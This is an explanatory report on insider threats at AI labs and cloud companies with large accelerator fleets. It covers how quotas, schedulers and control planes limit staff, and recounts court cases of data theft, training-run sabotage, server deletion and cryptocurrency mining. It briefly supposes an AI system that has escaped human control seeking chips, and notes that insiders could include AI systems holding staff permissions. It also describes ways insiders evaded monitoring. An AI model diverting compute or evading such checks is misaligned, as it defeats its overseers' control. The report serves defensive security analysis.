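# Insider Threats at Cloud Companies and AI Labs with Large Accelerator Fleets

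## Who counts as an insider and what access to an accelerator fleet means

An insider threat is the danger that someone an organisation trusts will use that trust to harm it. At companies that run the computers behind modern AI, the insiders are researchers, engineers, technicians and managers whose ordinary work gives them some power over very large numbers of specialised chips. How much of that computing power one of them could take, misuse or switch off depends on the software between them and the chips, and on how the company checks its staff.

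Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A fleet is all the accelerators that one company operates, across its clusters (groups of machines under common management) and data centres. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's fleet as a stack of layers. The hardware is at the bottom, followed by the software that allocates chips, the software that turns a researcher's code into instructions for a particular chip, and the applications at the top. A person's power over the fleet depends largely on which of these layers they can change.

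Fleets are large, and the company that uses one often does not own it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so staff at both the AI lab and the cloud company can have access to the same chips.

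One employee's access can matter to people outside the company because so few companies hold the chips. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres at the largest scale, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and all but Meta sell cloud services from their data centres. A criminal group, or an AI system that had escaped human control, would need chips to do anything at scale. As long as lawful companies hold most of them, those companies may be able to put more computing power into defence than any such opponent can put into attack. This counterweight argument assumes that the companies would use their chips for defence, and it fails if they do not control the chips they own. Ownership figures do not show who controls the chips at a given moment. Suppose lawful companies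 hold a thousand chips for every one an opponent holds. If an insider hands over one chip from each thousand, the companies lose 0.1% of their chips and the opponent's supply doubles.

### From a request to a running job

A job is a program submitted with a request for chips to run it on. Most large operators queue and schedule jobs in much the same way. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) describes how Kueue, the standard queuing system for the cluster software Kubernetes, works and presents its design as representative of production schedulers, including cloud companies' proprietary ones.

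To run a job, an engineer first specifies the program, the number and type of chips, and the priority. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kant* the system they built at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, where the job then joins a queue that belongs to the engineer's team or customer account. A quota is the amount of computing power that a person or team may use without further approval. The system compares the request with the team's quota for that model of chip and makes the job wait if too little remains. An operator can let teams borrow each other's unused quota or hold each team strictly to its own.

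Kueue does the same with a short sum:

available = quota − in use + borrowed

A queue can therefore never have more than its quota plus its borrowing limit. A team with a quota of 64 chips and permission to borrow 32 can run a 90-chip job on a quiet night, but a 100-chip job will stay in the queue until someone changes the cluster's configuration. Kunkerkar calls such a request "unfeasible". An insider who stays within the limit needs only ordinary access and a job that looks plausible. To exceed it, someone with privileged access, meaning permission to change or override systems that ordinary users can only use, has to change the settings.

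A job that passes the quota check goes to the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which accelerators, and when. In each round, Kueue's scheduler takes the job at the head of each queue, records the state of the cluster, sorts the jobs by priority or by how much each team has already used, and admits those that fit. Big jobs are all-or-nothing. Wongpanich and colleagues explain that a job at Google starts only when it has every chip it asked for. Google may leave some machines underused on purpose so that urgent work can start quickly.

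Priority can matter as much as quota. In ZTE's system, a high-priority job can push a lower-priority one off its chips, and a team can reclaim quota it has lent out, although Zeng and colleagues allow this only under strict conditions because evictions disrupt the cluster. Anyone who can raise a job's priority can take chips that others are using.

The control plane is the software that creates, configures, moves and deletes computing resources (engineers often count the scheduler as part of it). Once the scheduler has picked the machines for a job, the control plane starts the program on each one, connects the storage and the network, and stops the job on command. The best-known example is Google's Borg. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Borg divides its machines into cells,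 each with one logically central controller. The median cell has about 10,000 machines, according to a 2017 summary of the paper. An administrator of a controller like this can rewrite the quota or stop other people's jobs, as far as other safeguards allow.

The job then runs for anywhere from minutes to months. A long training job regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state that let it resume after a failure. Checkpoints include the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

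Most jobs are small. On clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, Zeng and colleagues report, more than nine in ten jobs need under eight GPUs, and all of these together take less than a tenth of the computing time. The few jobs that need 256 or more GPUs take over half. Presumably few people routinely run jobs that large, so a request for a thousand chips would look odd from almost anyone else.

### Who is an insider

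In this report, an insider is a person who has authorised access or inside knowledge, or keeps either after leaving, and uses it against the organisation's interests or rules. The definition includes rules to cover cases such as an employee who mines cryptocurrency on idle chips. That employee may wish the company no harm, but is still using the chips for something nobody approved.

Official definitions are wider. *Defining Insider Threats*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including custodians and repair people. It also counts damage caused by carelessness as an insider threat. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to reserve the word for people who misused their legitimate access or meant to. In May 2023 it adopted a definition close to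 CISA's, arguing that well-meaning staff also cause losses and that most definitions in the literature are based on access rather than malice.

The wide definition can cover too much. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, keep the older sense of an insider as someone who betrays trust, and point out that NPSA's new wording makes everyone an insider. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly complains that if "insider threat" includes a lost laptop, a misdirected email and a hacked website, it covers nearly every risk an organisation has. A company that wants to prevent accidents as well as betrayals may reasonably prefer the wide definition, but the narrow one is better for examining what one person could do on purpose.

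Current staff clearly count as insiders. Contractors also count, as do suppliers' employees who have access. Chip rental makes this last group large. For example, an engineer at a cloud company who maintains the machines that an AI lab rents could betray either company. Former staff count if they still have a working account or use what they learned inside. The second condition is hard to apply because there is no sharp line between inside knowledge and ordinary expertise. The 2019 breach of the bank Capital One is hard to classify for this reason, since the culprit had once worked for the bank's cloud supplier but got in through a misconfigured firewall.

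An outsider who steals an employee's password is not an insider, even though the control plane receives the same commands from the same account. The distinction matters because background checks can help against disloyal employees but not against password thieves. Requiring a second person to approve each sensitive command can stop both. An employee whom an outsider recruits does count as an insider. Martin and Mercer think that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service, can do the most harm.

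Staff who make mistakes also fall outside the definition. Their accidents still help show how much damage an insider could do, because if a mistyped command can take down a thousand machines, someone could do the same deliberately. Martin and Mercer add that their own definition works just as well with "entity" in place of "person", which would include AI systems that hold staff permissions.

### Four kinds of harm

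Theft of technical knowledge means taking designs, code or methods. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a former Google engineer convicted of taking thousands of pages of confidential AI material, including designs for custom hardware, to benefit China.

Theft of model weights means copying the trained model. An engineer with permission to read a checkpoint might send it to storage outside the company. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Their warning is a judgement about how easy it is to move files and doesn't describe a known case.

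Diversion is the use of an organisation's computing power for a purpose it has not approved. A researcher who submits a private money-making project as an experiment is diverting chips, even if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to computing jobs, systems or models. For example, an administrator who learns they are about to be fired might delete a training run and its checkpoints. An insider could also secretly corrupt the run and let it continue.

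These harms differ in how long the insider must stay hidden. Copying or deleting a file may take only minutes, and the company cannot undo the copying. An insider who diverts accelerators without removing the hardware benefits only while their jobs run, and the company gets the chips back once somebody notices. A large diversion therefore has to escape notice for as long as it lasts. The harms can also combine. Someone who steals the weights of a large model still needs accelerators to run it, and the nearest ones may be in the fleet that the weights came from.

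### What each role can reach

Companies draw the lines between jobs differently, and in a small lab one person may fill several of these roles. As a rough guide to normal permissions:

| Role | What the person can normally touch | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a quota | Submits jobs; reads the code and data of their own projects, and sometimes model weights | The quota plus whatever the team may borrow |
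| Cluster administrator | Sets quotas and priorities, adds and removes machines, stops any job | The clusters on which the account has rights |
| Reliability engineer, who keeps services running | Restarts and moves jobs, rolls out configuration changes, uses emergency access (a way to bypass normal approval during an outage) | Logs and later review of emergency use |
| Security engineer who administers the controls | Grants and withdraws permissions, sets approval rules, maintains logs and alerts | Colleagues who can see changes to the controls, where the company has arranged for that |
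| Data-centre technician | Handles machines, cables, power and cooling | The rooms that the badge opens; seldom any right to log in to jobs |
| Executive who decides allocations | Decides which teams and customers get chips, and approves exceptions | The need for other people to carry out the order |

Seniority is a poor guide to how much of a fleet an insider can affect. A technician with no software permissions can cut the power to a row of machines but would struggle to run anything on them, so the main worry with technicians is sabotage. A fairly junior reliability engineer may be able to send a faulty configuration to many clusters at once. Security engineers pose a particular difficulty because they maintain the controls that everyone else works under. Someone who can grant permissions can often grant them to an accomplice, or turn off the alert that would have reported the change.

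An executive needs no technical rights to divert accelerators. An instruction to give ten thousand chips to a new project looks like ordinary business to the administrator who carries it out, and no quota check will catch it because the quota changes to match. It counts as diversion only if the organisation has not approved the purpose. When the executive giving the order also normally gives that approval, only the board or the owners may be able to say that the use is unauthorised.

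## Court cases about stolen data and technical secrets

Court records are a good source on what people have done with this kind of access, because both sides have to put their evidence before a judge. Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. A complaint or an indictment contains only what prosecutors believe they can prove. A guilty verdict means a jury accepted it, though the judge can still throw out part of the verdict.

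Three cases involving cloud companies and AI labs are at different stages. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, has been convicted and has had her final sentencing. Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, is appealing his conviction, after the trial judge threw out half of it. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, has been charged but not tried.

### Paige Thompson and the Capital One breach

Thompson worked as a systems engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, until 2016. In March 2019, without a staff account, she copied the records of credit card applicants at Capital One, a US bank that kept the records on AWS.

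Thompson exploited a mistake by the customer, Capital One, which used a web application firewall to filter requests coming to its website from the internet. Machines on AWS can request temporary credentials from an internal service, so the customer doesn't have to store a password on each one. The service is meant to answer only the machine itself, but a badly configured firewall will forward an outsider's request as its own and send back the reply. The outsider then has credentials with whatever permissions the customer gave the firewall, and Capital One had given its firewall far more than it needed. According to the criminal complaint, Thompson could list more than 700 storage folders, and she copied data out of them with the same commands a legitimate user would type.

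She had written a program that searched AWS for other customers with the same fault. It gave her access to data at 200 or more organisations, and she took data from at least 30. Capital One's files alone covered about 98 million Americans. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* gives 106 million Americans, but that figure seems to come from the bank's first estimate and to include about six million Canadians.

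Thompson also put cryptocurrency-mining software on servers in some of the victims' accounts. The victims paid for the computing time and she kept the proceeds. She didn't need to break in again, because some of the stolen credentials let her run programs as well as read files. An AI lab's cloud account often has permission to start accelerators up to the lab's quota, so credentials stolen in the same way could let an outsider divert the lab's accelerators as well as take its data.

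Capital One did not notice the copying. Thompson gave herself away by posting about it on GitHub, from an account linked to her real name, and by describing it in online messages to acquaintances. On July 17, 2019, almost four months after the copying, someone emailed the bank to say that its data seemed to be on GitHub. The FBI arrested her twelve days later.

In June 2022 a Seattle jury convicted Paige Thompson of wire fraud, unauthorised access to computers and damaging a computer, but acquitted her of identity theft. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already spent in custody and five years of probation. Prosecutors appealed the sentence as too lenient, and a federal appeals court set it aside in March 2025.

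Lasnik then imposed much the same sentence again. CyberScoop reports that it consists of time served, five years of supervised release, including three in home confinement, 250 hours of community service and $40.7 million in restitution. The federal sentencing guidelines range was 135 to 168 months in prison, and prosecutors had asked for 84 months. Lasnik admitted that he had explained the first sentence poorly. He accepted the appeals court's view that probation alone would not deter others enough, but gave more weight to Thompson's mental health, her eventual compliance with the terms of her release, and his doubts about whether a transgender prisoner would get proper medical care. He also noted that she had not sold the data and had alerted someone who was able to warn the bank.

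Thompson had no staff account, so she counts as an insider only if she relied on what she had learned at Amazon. She presumably understood AWS credentials better than most people do, but a skilled stranger could have written the same search program, because Amazon documents the credential service for its customers and security researchers had been warning about this kind of relayed request for years. Amazon blamed the customer's settings and not the underlying cloud. That explanation suited Amazon, but it fits the route that prosecutors described.

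The case is therefore better classed as an outside intrusion by a former employee, which vetting AWS's current staff would not have prevented. Narrower permissions for the firewall would have stopped it. A credential service that rejects relayed requests, which Amazon began to offer in November 2019, might also have done so.

The Thompson case is still useful for judging scale. Thompson reached 200 organisations with one program because they all rented from the same platform and had made the same mistake. An AWS employee with rights over the control plane would not need customers to make mistakes, but would have to get past internal approvals and logs that Thompson did not face.

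### Linwei Ding and Google's chip systems

Ding, also known as Leon Ding, was an insider. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs run machine-learning jobs efficiently in its data centres. The job entitled him to read confidential documents about the hardware and the software that manages it, and he used only this access.

Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors sorted the material into seven groups of trade secrets, which covered the design of Google's TPU chips and its TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Some documents dealt with Google's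 cluster management system, which assigns jobs to chips.

Ding took descriptions of a scheduler, but nothing in the documents would have let him start a job, raise a quota or switch off a machine. In principle, knowing how a scheduler works makes it easier to look for its weak points, but prosecutors argued that Ding wanted to build a competitor to Google's fleet and did not accuse him of planning anything against it.

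According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them. Prosecutors said that this helped him avoid immediate detection. Software that monitors files leaving a company often checks for known documents or for labels attached to them, and a new PDF of pasted text doesn't match a known document or carry a label. Bringing the files to Google's own cloud service may also have helped, since such uploads are not unusual on Google's network.

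In 2022, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and he spent several months in China that winter. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and became its chief executive. According to China Money Network, prosecutors had evidence that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google did not know about either company. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the door of a Google building on several days in December 2023, so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

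Early that December, Google detected Ding uploading further files from China to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan. Google cut off his access and searched his past network activity only after learning this. The search revealed the uploads that had begun about nineteen months earlier, in May 2022.

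Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. By then, Google's monitoring had detected him moving documents out of the company, Google had questioned him, and he had signed the statement about deleting files. Google's staff responded poorly to the alert and left his access in place.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to fourteen counts by charging each of the seven groups of secrets twice, once as theft and once as economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit anyone other than the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. It carries up to fifteen years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft.

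In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on August 20 that a federal judge had thrown out part of the conviction. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. The ruling overturned the seven espionage convictions and left the seven theft convictions in place.

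The prosecution's evidence about China came largely from Ding's own sales material. In presentations to investors, he cited Chinese policies that favour AI. He also wrote, in an application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, that he planned to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power. An entrepreneur looking for money in China might write such things whether or not any official supported him. Gekker and colleagues describe a Google engineer convicted of taking AI secrets to benefit China, which matches the jury's verdict, but the judge has since set aside that part of the verdict.

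In September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Some accounts put his fine at $2,500 and others at $25,000. Either way, the penalty is light, since each of the seven counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

On October 19 the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft, under a 2023 law against foreigners who take part in or profit from significant theft of American trade secrets. One was Zhisuan. The others were the investment firm MiraclePlus, which backs start-ups and runs programmes for founders, and three partnerships connected with it. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The law does not require a finding that a foreign state was involved, so the sanctions are compatible with the August acquittal. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's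 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge's low opinion of Ding's tradecraft is more worrying for anyone protecting a fleet than an espionage conviction would have been. Ding was disorganised and had no proven help from a state, yet he copied documents for about a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies. A careful thief with professional support would presumably have avoided his mistake of giving a talk about it.

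### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, and he is presumed innocent. The description of his conduct below comes from prosecutors.

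Alfozan was on the company's product team and could enter its buildings, but he had no authority to use the room or join meetings in it. OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on about September 28.

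Executives often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room. A recording could have revealed much about OpenAI's strategy and technical progress. It would not have contained model weights or, unless someone read out a password, given anyone control of a chip. The accusation is relevant here because software permissions cover only part of what an engineer can reach. A badge that opens the office also brings the engineer close to conversations far above their level of access.

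Prosecutors cite security footage and the contents of a bag. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery. On October 5 he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) describes the October 5 footage as coming from a hidden camera. OpenAI had already found the recorder by then, so it was presumably watching to see who came back for it. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found Alfozan's wallet and identification beside a second, similar recorder.

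The rest are searches and questions typed into software. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a small news site's account based on Justice Department statements and other press reports, describes two sets of them. Prosecutors allege that from mid-August to mid-September, Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to ask about OpenAI's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, and about where its leaders met outside partners. The Justice Department did not name the tool or describe it as AI. Some of the questions read like requests to an AI assistant, such as one asking for a list of the day's meetings in a particular room. If the tool was an internal assistant, it quickly gathered information that an employee would otherwise have had to ask colleagues for, and it kept a record of who had asked.

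The second set came from a chatbot account in the name of Alfozan's wife. Investigators say the account shared several identifiers with his. In late September its user asked how to build, install, disguise and remotely operate a recorder. On September 27 and 28 the user entered details of the device that OpenAI later found, including its MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware. Proof of that match would link the account to the recorder, but the government would still have to prove who was typing.

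In a public statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said it used its AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it, then referred the matter to the FBI. It has not explained what the models did. The evidence that prosecutors have made public could also have come from ordinary security work, with cameras, a bag and account records, and a company that sells AI has a reason to credit its models. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said that, as of mid-October, it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

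The charge is narrower than officials' public statements about the case. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries at most five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. But the FBI director described an attempt to capture secrets about the company's most advanced technology, and the local US Attorney called the case a national security matter. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, told the BBC that the allegations seemed completely out of character and asked the public to withhold judgement.

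Most of the argument in court so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had cited frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, according to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' allegation that his wife and infant son left after the arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bail in full, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque.

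Five weeks later, on November 24, Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming the investigation was over.

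The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. Their motion again pointed to Alfozan's extensive communications with Saudi officials. Those contacts matter for bail because they could give him a way out of the country, but they don't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for a recording. Many foreign nationals have relatives or friends in government. Tse's ruling does not change the eavesdropping charge, and a jury could convict Alfozan without learning why he wanted the recordings.

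### Insiders who never reach a court

All three people drew attention in ways a more careful person might have avoided. Thompson wrote about what she had done, Ding spoke at an investor conference under his own name, and whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI left it behind a television. Someone who copies a file and tells nobody leaves much less to find, and nothing is missing because the company still has its own copy.

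Even when a company notices a theft, the case reaches court only if the company reports it, investigators gather enough evidence, and prosecutors decide it is worth bringing. Suppose that companies notice half of all serious thefts by staff and report one in five of those, and that prosecutors bring charges in half the cases they receive. Then one theft in twenty would reach court. These fractions are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply real ones, so a count of court cases cannot give the rate at which insiders betray AI companies.

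Companies have good reasons to keep insider theft quiet. A public case shows customers that the company could not protect its systems, and a trade secrets trial requires it to discuss those secrets with outsiders. Dismissing the employee and settling privately is also quicker. Google first handled Ding's case privately, by interviewing him and having him sign a promise. If Google had not heard about the conference in Beijing, he might have left with the documents and without any public record.

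Companies can also keep outside intrusions private. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that OpenAI had told neither the public nor the FBI. The breach contributed to one employee's complaints to the board about security.

Court records may undercount insiders and also exaggerate the share who work for foreign states. Prosecutors have more reason to spend time on a case with possible foreign government involvement, and officials announce such cases as national security matters. In Ding's case, the judge found after a full trial that the evidence for the alleged link to a foreign government was insufficient. In Alfozan's case, a judge has remarked that the government does not yet have evidence of such a link, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

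A conviction can prove that something is possible. An engineer with ordinary read access was able to take two thousand pages out of Google over about a year, so any estimate of what such an engineer can do should be at least that high. The case doesn't set an upper limit, because people who did more may not have been caught.

Court records are an even weaker guide to the diversion of chips than to theft. An employee who runs a private job inside an approved quota takes nothing away and may not have committed a computer crime at all. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated the main federal law against computer misuse, because his job entitled him to use the database and his motive was irrelevant under that law. Prosecutors might still be able to charge an employee who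 misuses chips with fraud or theft, but many employers would dismiss the person or sue, as the Chinese company ByteDance sued an intern. The lack of a prominent conviction for diverting a large number of accelerators is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

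## Incidents in which insiders diverted or disrupted computing power

Evidence about insiders' control of computing power comes from cases in which they stopped, deleted, borrowed or shipped away the machines they worked with, since stealing a design document doesn't give anyone control of a chip. Six such cases since 2017 are documented well enough in public to compare. Two involved clusters for AI development, both in China, and none took place at any of the five hyperscalers.

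### Training runs at ByteDance

Tian Keyu was a graduate student at Peking University and, from 2021, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. Two months later, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. Fortune (2024) found posts that put the damage at up to $10 million, and others claiming that the intern attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". According to another rumour, more than 8,000 GPUs were affected.

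In June and July 2024, a ByteDance intern who was unhappy with how his team allocated resources wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs, according to the company's notice to all staff on November 5, 2024 (summarised in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 凤凰网, 2026). ByteDance confirmed the interference but called the figures of 8,000 GPUs and $10 million or more seriously exaggerated, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (凤凰网, 2026). The company also said the interference did not affect official projects or other parts of the business (TechNode, 2024).

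ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his pay, but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian accepts the award, which he describes as equal to three years of intern's pay plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the award does not reflect how much computing time was lost.

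Tian gave his account in a podcast on October 12, 2026. He admitted to stopping or freezing another intern's jobs about five times in some ten days, each time by manually running a program that GPT had written for him. Former colleagues responded with a document that describes four months of interference with two projects. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, while Goku, a video-generation project that began in April 2024, soon received far more computing power. ByteDance's own dates imply that the interference lasted longer than Tian said but less than four months.

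The sabotage the colleagues describe is hard to recognise. In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of the data, and the chips combine their results before any goes on to the next step. A fault on one machine can therefore slow or spoil the whole run. It may look like a broken chip, bad data or a wrong setting, and engineers have to rerun the job to rule out each possibility. The team did this from May to July, and the colleagues allege that Tian took part in the discussions.

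The team found the cause by chance on July 30, when a member noticed odd changes to one machine's DataLoader, a standard component that feeds data to the chips. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. The next day the team found more code in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. Three people have signed the document, and 凤凰网 confirmed from their public profiles that all had been ByteDance interns and that two were joint first authors on Goku. They were in a position to know what happened, but they were also among the people whose work Tian had disrupted.

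Tian denies that he was after computing power and says he never lacked GPUs. His own approved project had more than a thousand, according to the colleagues' document, which gives his denial some support. But he also told an interviewer that he had stopped the other intern's program to free resources for other researchers. When a job is stopped, the scheduler gives its chips to whoever is next in the queue, so someone with no power to raise a quota can still influence who gets them.

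ByteDance acted quickly once it identified Tian. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he soon could not log in to anything, including the company's chat program.

### Logins that outlived permission

Sudhish Ramesh worked at Cisco, the American network equipment company, on the platform team behind WebEx Teams, a video-meeting and messaging service that ran on Amazon's cloud. He resigned in April 2018. On September 24, five months later, he ran code that deleted 456 of the service's virtual machines, which are simulated computers, many of which can run on one physical server.

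The deletion shut down more than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million of staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*. Ramesh pleaded guilty to accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. In December 2020 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $15,000 fine.

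According to Bradbury's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, Ramesh got in with an Amazon access key from his time at Cisco. An access key is a pair of codes that a program uses to sign its commands. Amazon's systems check the signature and the permissions attached to it, but they cannot detect that the person holding the key has resigned. The key can therefore keep working after a company has collected a former employee's laptop and badge and closed their email account.

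To remove a departing worker's access, a company therefore needs a list of every credential the person created or could have copied, including any in scripts that other people still depend on. It then has to replace the shared credentials and check that nothing breaks, which is tedious and easy to postpone. Credentials that expire after a few hours reduce the problem because a forgotten one soon stops working, rather than remaining able to delete hundreds of machines five months later.

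Ramesh never explained his motive in court, and prosecutors were "perplexed" that he had made himself so easy to find. He used his work computer, which still held his searches for how to delete Amazon servers, and a Google Cloud account paid for with his own credit card. A more careful person with the same key could have done the same damage and been much harder to trace.

A Beijing company made a similar mistake with someone who still worked there. Its department for AI-made short dramas had moved to a new cluster, and the company told the staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one. All of them, including an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, replied "received", but the company had not blocked their logins.

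On the afternoon of September 3, 2024, Wang logged in to the old cluster with his previous account and looked for his department's folder, but it was gone. He opened the AI games department's folder and tried to list its contents, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He then entered a command to delete everything in the folder and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

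According to *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), the deletion affected about 89 terabytes of data and stopped all the games department's research projects. The folder had held the models the department had developed and their training data. In Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models, a court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system, sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan ($28,000). A higher court dismissed his appeal in June 2026.

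Wang needed only an account that could delete another department's files, not administrator rights over the fleet. The company had a rule that would have prevented the damage and had collected acknowledgements of it, but its software still enforced the old permissions.

### Mining on an employer's supercomputer

Cryptocurrency mining is a repetitive calculation that earns new units of the currency, so it turns computing time directly into money. It is most profitable when someone else pays for the electricity. An employee who mines at work wants the machine to keep running. Paige Thompson mined on hijacked customer accounts. The two best-known workplace cases involve government research centres.

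From May to September 2017, three employees mined bitcoin at the nuclear research centre in Sarov, a closed Russian city. They worked mostly at night on unused computers and cost the centre $17,700, according to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The court sentenced Andrei Rybkin to three years and three months in a penal colony for offences that included spreading a harmful computer virus. It gave Andrei Shatokhin a four-year suspended sentence and fined Denis Baykov 450,000 roubles (about $7,000).

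Accounts differ on which machines the engineers used. According to early reports, such as Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), they were caught after connecting to the internet a supercomputer that the centre normally kept offline. The court's press service later described unused work computers on the institute's local network, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019). The men may have used both. Press reports give no figures for how much bitcoin they mined or how much of the supercomputer's capacity they used.

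Even the whole machine would be small by current standards. It could perform 1,000 trillion operations a second, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019). One Nvidia H100 roughly matches that speed in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. But supercomputer ratings normally use more precise arithmetic, which an H100 does more slowly, so about fifteen H100s is a fairer equivalent.

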